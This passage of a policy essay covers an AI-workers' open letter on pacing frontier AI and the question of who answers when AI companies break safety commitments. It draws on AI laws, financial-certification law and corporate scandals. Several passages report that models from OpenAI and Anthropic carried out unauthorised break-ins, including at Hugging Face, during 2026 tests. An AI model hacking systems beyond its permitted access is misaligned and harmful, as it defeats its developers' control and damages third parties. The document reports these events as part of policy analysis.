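| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

By 4 August the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had more than 1,300 signatories, according to the congressman Josh Gottheimer, who supported it (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, 2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had also backed it (Allwork.Space, *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort*, 2026).

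Among the chief executives of the four largest employers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the letter, but Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg did not. OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety signed, as did Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), so OpenAI gave its endorsement without its chief executive's signature.

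Altman's missing signature probably matters less than it seems. He told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An official endorsement also commits OpenAI's reputation more clearly than a personal signature would. But his remark should change how outsiders read the other 330 signatures from OpenAI. Those employees were agreeing with a text their employer had helped write, so they took less risk than people who sign a letter against their employer.

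The anonymous signatures do not fully fit this explanation. Anthropic's staff knew that their chief executive had signed, yet a larger share of them withheld their names than at OpenAI or Meta. Some may have worried more about strangers online than about their managers. The share was highest at Google, which was not one of the two companies whose endorsement was reported at the time.

The cautious wording attracted signatures but made each one less informative. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the letter could not have included much more and still attracted so many important people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could destroy humanity, objected that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it.

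The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI might do more harm than good if done carelessly, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a rushed one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". An outsider who saw only their names might have assumed all three wanted AI to slow down.

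A named comment can be more convincing than a signature because it puts the employee at more risk. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Managers at Google would find that sentence harder to overlook than one more name on a list of a thousand. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, and most of those 70 did not criticise their employer.

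Employees who resign give up more than those who only sign. Jacob Coxon, Sofia Liguori and David Robinson all signed the letter in July and had left Anthropic, Google and OpenAI respectively by the end of October. Coxon's posts then drew far more public attention than his signature had, probably partly because they were much blunter than the letter, but readers also knew that he had given up his job.

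### A letter that asked for more

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, recorded signatures from companies' staff and leaders separately. It found signatures from six current employees at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none from the leadership of any of the three. Nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. The one company leader it recorded as signing was Peng Zhang, chief executive of Z.ai, the Chinese company that had joined the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai.

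"Pacing the Frontier" listed 1,054 people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on its first day, about 70 times as many as those 15 employees. The content of the two letters must explain some of the gap, since a ban would stop work that the signatories' employers are racing to finish. But the letters were also nine months apart. In that time AI improved quickly, and a week before the second letter OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The second letter's organisers had also gathered support specifically among AI companies' employees.

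Each of the 15 signatures is stronger evidence of serious concern than a signature on the longer list, because an employee with mild concerns would be unlikely to ask for a ban on their employer's main project. But 15 people are poor evidence of what their colleagues think, so a government that wants to know how widespread concern is inside AI companies would learn more from the longer list.

Zhang's signature is difficult to interpret. His company builds advanced models, so he had more to lose than an ordinary employee if people took what he signed seriously. He may have been sincere, but an insincere rival of the leading companies might also have signed, because a ban that stopped the leaders first could benefit a company behind them.

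### Why people distrust leaders

Polls suggest that Americans trust scientists more than they trust AI companies. In an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. In a Pew report published in April 2025, about six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

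These questions do not compare AI executives with their own researchers, and people who trust scientists in general may not trust scientists paid by an AI company. In a 2019 Pew survey, nearly six in ten Americans said they trusted research findings less if an industry group had funded them. People may therefore believe a researcher's signature on a safety commitment more than a chief executive's, but the difference is probably smaller than the gap between the two newer polls suggests.

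People have good reasons to suspect executives of seeking publicity. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development in September 2026. A reputation for caution could appeal to investors and customers. But OpenAI said it would delay its share sale beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. Such a delay costs a company more than signing a commitment does, though a company might also delay because it expects a better price later.

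The leading companies could also gain from regulation. A government limit on how fast companies improve their models might keep the leaders ahead, and smaller rivals might struggle to pay for the required tests. Altman has acknowledged this suspicion. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, he said that companies had to find a way of pacing AI that did not look like collusion or regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulators (*上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态*, 2026). He did not sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause, which he said lacked technical detail about what to pause.

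His change of position could be sincere, since the Hugging Face break-in happened in between, or it could be convenient. Outsiders cannot tell from his statements alone. But OpenAI lost time in a race by pausing some of its training after the break-in, and a company interested only in publicity would have had less reason to do that.

The warnings are somewhat more credible because rival companies agree on them. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that consensus among companies with "many bitter rivalries" was a warning people should take seriously. A false alarm that helped one company would usually hurt another, which would then have a reason to contradict it. This argument is weaker for claims that benefit all the leading companies, such as that the government should restrict who can build advanced AI.

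### Why people discount staff

Employees who own shares in their company would benefit from the same regulations as its executives, so they face this suspicion too. But critics more often object that staff who sign cannot deliver what they ask for and do not speak for their colleagues.

Some numbers support the second objection. The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whose calculation Mowshowitz quotes, divided each company's signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" by its number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because Trask counted signatories from all of Google but compared them only with DeepMind's staff. Overall, about 96% of the employees he counted had not signed by that evening.

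Most of the staff who did not sign the letter may have agreed with it but not seen it, or had no strong opinion. Some may have thought it wrong. An outsider cannot tell which from the list of signatures, and would need an anonymous survey of a random sample of staff. Senior researchers were much better represented on the list than staff as a whole, so it is a better guide to what experts think than to what the average employee thinks.

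The list also includes people with no special knowledge of AI research, such as recruiters, salespeople and a content producer. They were entitled to sign because the letter was open to all employees, but people who see a headline about a thousand AI workers may think a thousand researchers examined the evidence. Many signatories gave no job title, so readers cannot easily count the researchers.

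Politicians have nonetheless used the staff's warnings. Gottheimer cited "the serious warnings from the people building them" when he asked for mandatory rules. He was relying on what the signatories knew, so it did not matter that few of them could commit a company to anything.

Lawmakers who wanted the companies to act had to address those in charge. In September 2026, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading AI companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Engineers could not have brought such an agreement into force, however many of them signed it. When John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed in July, he similarly wrote that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

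Later that month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This offer would be harder for an insincere company to copy, because it would run a much larger risk of being caught breaking its safety commitments, provided that the evaluators could choose what to examine and publish what they found.

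## Who answers when a promise is broken

When an evaluator finds that an AI company has broken a safety commitment, who answers for it, and how, still depends largely on what kind of document was signed. The company might pay a fine, an executive might lose a job, or the people who vouched for the promise might lose only credibility.

| Document | Who bears a legal penalty | Who loses a position | Who loses reputation |
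|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitment | The company, if a law makes the promise enforceable | Executives, if the board acts | The company and whoever spoke for it |
| Personal statement | Usually nobody | Usually nobody, although staff may lose a job for having signed | The signatory |
| Certification | The signatory, if it was knowingly false, and often the company | The signatory, whom a court or regulator may also ban from similar jobs | The signatory and the company |

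A fine on a company comes out of its shareholders' money. The chief executive who broke the promise may lose a little as a shareholder, but keeps the job and salary unless the board decides otherwise.

### What AI laws punish

The European Union and California can now penalise companies for breaking some safety commitments, and New York and Illinois will be able to from 2027. None of their AI laws requires an individual executive to pay the penalty.

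*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it, up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must take account of any commitments the company made in a code of practice when it sets the amount, so signing the code can affect the fine.

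The same fine applies to a company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A false claim about a safety framework in a blog post is not grounds for a fine by itself. The Commission could fine the company only if it asked about the framework and received a false answer, or showed that the company had broken another part of the act.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission sends its preliminary findings to the company, which has at least 21 days to respond. Whoever responds must enclose written proof of authority to act for the company, but this does not make that person liable for the fine.

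California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses false statements more directly. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that develops the most advanced models and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. The act dropped the officer's signature that SB 1047 would have required.

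New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same rule on false statements, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 had higher penalties, which they agreed to lower when the governor signed it, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). That bill also required companies to make senior personnel responsible for compliance. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a company to name three points of contact to receive officials' inquiries. It also preserves the company's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a disaster.

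Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 with the same penalties as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law will also require yearly outside audits of large developers' compliance starting in 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a company expects to gain $50 million by releasing a model before finishing the promised tests, and sees a one-in-five chance of a $1 million penalty. Its expected penalty is $200,000, which would not change the decision on its own. Penalties for several violations could add up, though, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity.

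The Attorney General also has to find out that a company has broken the law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and official suspicion. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the further worry that companies can reduce their risk of making a false statement about catastrophic risks by saying less about them.

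The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 were an early test of these laws. SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by OpenAI's models, which the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One difficulty is that losing control of a model generally counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said in September that his team was looking "very closely" at both companies, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026).

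The European Commission was preparing formal investigations in early December but had so far only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers doubt that the Commission's powers cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the AI Act exempts research.

Securities law comes closer to holding individuals at AI companies liable. When an American company registers shares for sale to the public, its chief executive, finance chief and most of its directors must sign the registration statement. If the statement contains a serious falsehood, investors who bought the shares can sue every signatory and director. Individuals can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably. Anthropic's directors would therefore run some personal risk if its October filing misled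 investors about safety. But only investors could recover money this way, and people harmed by a model would need a different law.

### How rarely certifiers are punished

Executives face much heavier penalties under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than under any AI law. Besides the prison terms, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $5 million if the certification was wilful, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*.

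Prosecutors have seldom managed to use these penalties. Madigan wrote in *SOX* that only a handful of cases had reached court four years after the act passed. In civil enforcement, the SEC has also done little to pursue false certifications in more than two decades, and most of the executives it has accused ran smaller companies, according to a study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025).

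The best-known prosecution, of HealthSouth founder Richard Scrushy, failed. The hospital company had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars, and several of its finance executives pleaded guilty and testified against him. But in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge, including false certification (The New York Sun, *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*). Weston Smith, a former finance chief who had admitted certifying false accounts, was sentenced to 27 months in prison. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered Scrushy to pay almost $2.9 billion.

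Few prosecutions could also mean that the threat works and executives check before they sign. The spread of sub-certifications suggests that they at least ask for reassurance. But Asare, Cunningham and Wright (2007) warned in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that people with new legal duties would carry them out in ways that limit their own liability, which might make financial reports worse. An AI executive who could go to prison for signing a false certificate might also work harder to soften its wording than to improve the tests.

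Tougher prosecutors might not solve this. Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, examines more than 100 prosecutions since the 2008 financial crisis and criticises the common view that corporate crime persists because officials lack the will to jail managers. A chief executive's lawyers can usually say that their client trusted subordinates, and to convict, a jury has to be sure that this is untrue.

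### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, tries to prevent this by requiring a bank to give each of its most senior people a written statement of what they are responsible for. Regulators approve these people before they start.

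If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can look up who was responsible for that area. They can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. They have to prove this failure, but not that the manager knew about the breach. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the plan before the regime began.

In a December 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest banks and insurers, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. Firms may have been reluctant to criticize the regime to their own regulator, and the evaluation had no comparable group of banks outside it. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that banks accept the regime than that it prevents scandals.

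Regulators have punished few people under the regime, but one case closely resembles the problem of signing for technical work. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure TSB had enough evidence that its main supplier was ready.

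Abarca had accepted assurances that he should have examined more closely, but nobody accused him of lying. An AI executive might make the same mistake with a reassuring summary of safety tests. Abarca also had to pay his fine himself, because the Prudential Regulation Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees.

In another case, a 2019 letter from Barclays assured the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, that the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, had not been close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The bank's chair sent the letter, but the regulator banned and fined Staley, who had approved it knowing that it was misleading. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and set the fine at about £1.1 million.

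The government now considers the regime too burdensome. In July 2025 it proposed to cut the burden by half and to remove from legislation the rules that make firms certify each year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. It kept the central idea that a named senior manager answers for each area.

### Where the blame fell at Volkswagen

Engineers have reason to fear that their signatures would help companies blame them. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could cheat emissions tests. The company has since paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and other costs, and prosecutors in two countries have pursued the people involved.

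The first person sent to prison over Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software was James Liang, an engineer who had helped to develop it. In August 2017 an American judge sentenced him to 40 months, more than the prosecutors had requested. In December another judge gave seven years to Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with American environmental regulators and misled them.

Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive, resigned within days of the scandal. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. In 2021 he agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million as part of a settlement of about €288 million, of which insurers paid about €270 million. His German trial opened in September 2024, but the court soon suspended it because of his health. He has denied wrongdoing.

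Courts also convicted other senior people. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi subsidiary, confessed in 2023 that he had let sales continue when he should have suspected that the cars were rigged. He received a 21-month suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison, while the most senior of the four, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's management board, received a 15-month suspended sentence.

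Blame therefore fell most heavily on mid-level employees. Prosecutors could connect them to the software through emails and meetings, but it was harder to prove what a chief executive knew. A signed promise from Winterkorn to obey emissions law would not have made that easier. A duty like Britain's might have helped, because prosecutors would have asked what he did to prevent cheating instead of what he knew about it.

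### The case against SolarWinds' security chief

In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russia hid malicious code in software updates from the company SolarWinds and used it to enter government networks. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its chief information security officer, for fraud. The SEC did not sue the chief executive or the finance chief.

The main evidence was a security statement on SolarWinds' website that described strong password rules and limits on access to important systems. According to the SEC, Brown knew from internal reports that this was untrue. The SEC also alleged that he had signed sub-certifications about security controls, and that senior executives relied on them when reporting to investors.

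In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the claims about the website statement to continue against both the company and Brown. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. No court found Brown liable, but he had spent two years defending himself.

A security statement on a website is much like an AI company's safety framework, so the judge's decision suggests that a false description of safety practices could amount to fraud if it misleads investors. The decision also shows that signing is risky for technical specialists, because investigators can compare a specific signed statement with the specialist's emails, while the chief executive can argue that they relied on that statement.

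HealthSouth, Volkswagen and SolarWinds are famous cases and may not be typical. But blame seems most likely to fall on people lower in the company when the law requires proof of what a person knew, since specialists know the most. British regulators could fine TSB's chief information officer without such proof.

### Sub-certification and silence

Signatures can also affect people who do not sign. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) describes an experiment about employees who discover a superior's fraud. For some participants, the superior had signed a sub-certification declaring that there was no fraud, while for others there was no sub-certification. The researchers separately varied whether the employee discovered the fraud before or after the company filed its reports with the SEC.

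Participants were less willing to report the fraud when the superior had signed, partly because they felt less personally responsible for reporting it. Whether the reports had already been filed made no difference. The researchers had expected people to be less willing after filing, because managers might then seem less likely to investigate.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, and a real employee would have more to fear. Its results are still a warning to AI companies that want only their heads of safety to sign. A tester who knows that the head of safety left out a bad result may think that only the person who signed is responsible for the lie and for correcting it. Asking the tester to sign for the same results might restore some of the tester's sense of responsibility, though Lowe and colleagues did not test this.

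### Risks to staff who sign or speak

An engineer who refuses to sign a false statement, or reports one, may be fired for it. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the company had reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about weak security, and that this was part of the reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that raising concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes, because a manager who wants to punish someone can usually find another reason to give.

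Companies can also penalise former staff financially for speaking out. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to the shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

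Altman may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare. But if so, his signature did not show that he knew what he had signed, and he suffered no legal penalty for it.

California's SB 53 now protects some of the people who would be asked to sign. It bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees can report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

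Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who files a report monthly updates on what the company has done, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

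The definition covers the testers and safety managers in most proposals for technical signatures. It may leave out an engineer who trains models and notices a problem by chance. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct. It also protects people who refuse to take part in breaking a statute, so a tester who would not sign a false statement about a safety framework should have a good case.

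SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes the same concern to a journalist or raises it in an open letter. Someone who signed the "Right to Warn" letter today would still depend mostly on their employer's tolerance.

New York's amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there have only the state's general law. Illinois's AI law includes whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

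A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with members of both parties in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide, in any role, if they told regulators, Congress or their own managers about a substantial danger from AI, even one that broke no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away. But this bill too is about reporting to officials and managers, so it would do little for people who sign public letters.

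### When the signatory leaves

People in AI change jobs often. A company's commitment still stands after they leave, but keeping it may no longer be anyone's job. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, its promise of computing power had three years left. John Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment work, then left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI never announced who was responsible for providing the computing power after that.

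A certification works differently because it covers a particular period. A finance chief who leaves in June remains answerable for the report they certified in March, and the successor certifies the next one. Carlos Abarca had already left TSB when the regulator fined him. An engineer who signed for a model's tests would likewise remain answerable for them after moving to a rival, and would therefore need a copy of the signed statement and some access to the records behind it.

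A promise about the future needs someone to take it over when the person responsible leaves, and a board can arrange this by attaching the duty to an office instead of a person. For example, it might resolve that the company will give the safety team a fixed number of chips, that the chief technology officer must deliver them and report to the board every quarter, and that the chief executive takes over the duty whenever that post is empty. A new chief technology officer would then inherit the duty on the first day, and if nobody had taken it on, the board would notice the missing report.

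Anthropic already has such an office, the Responsible Scaling Officer. When Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish in October 2024, he took on the duties that the policy assigns to the post.

A successor can still inherit a duty without the knowledge needed to carry it out. British banks must therefore take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information the job requires, often through a written handover from the person leaving. If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, someone else can normally fill the post for up to 12 weeks without the regulators' approval. An AI company could ask a departing head of safety for a similar note listing each promise in force, unfinished test and unanswered objection. The successor could sign to confirm having read it, and could not later claim not to have known about the promises.
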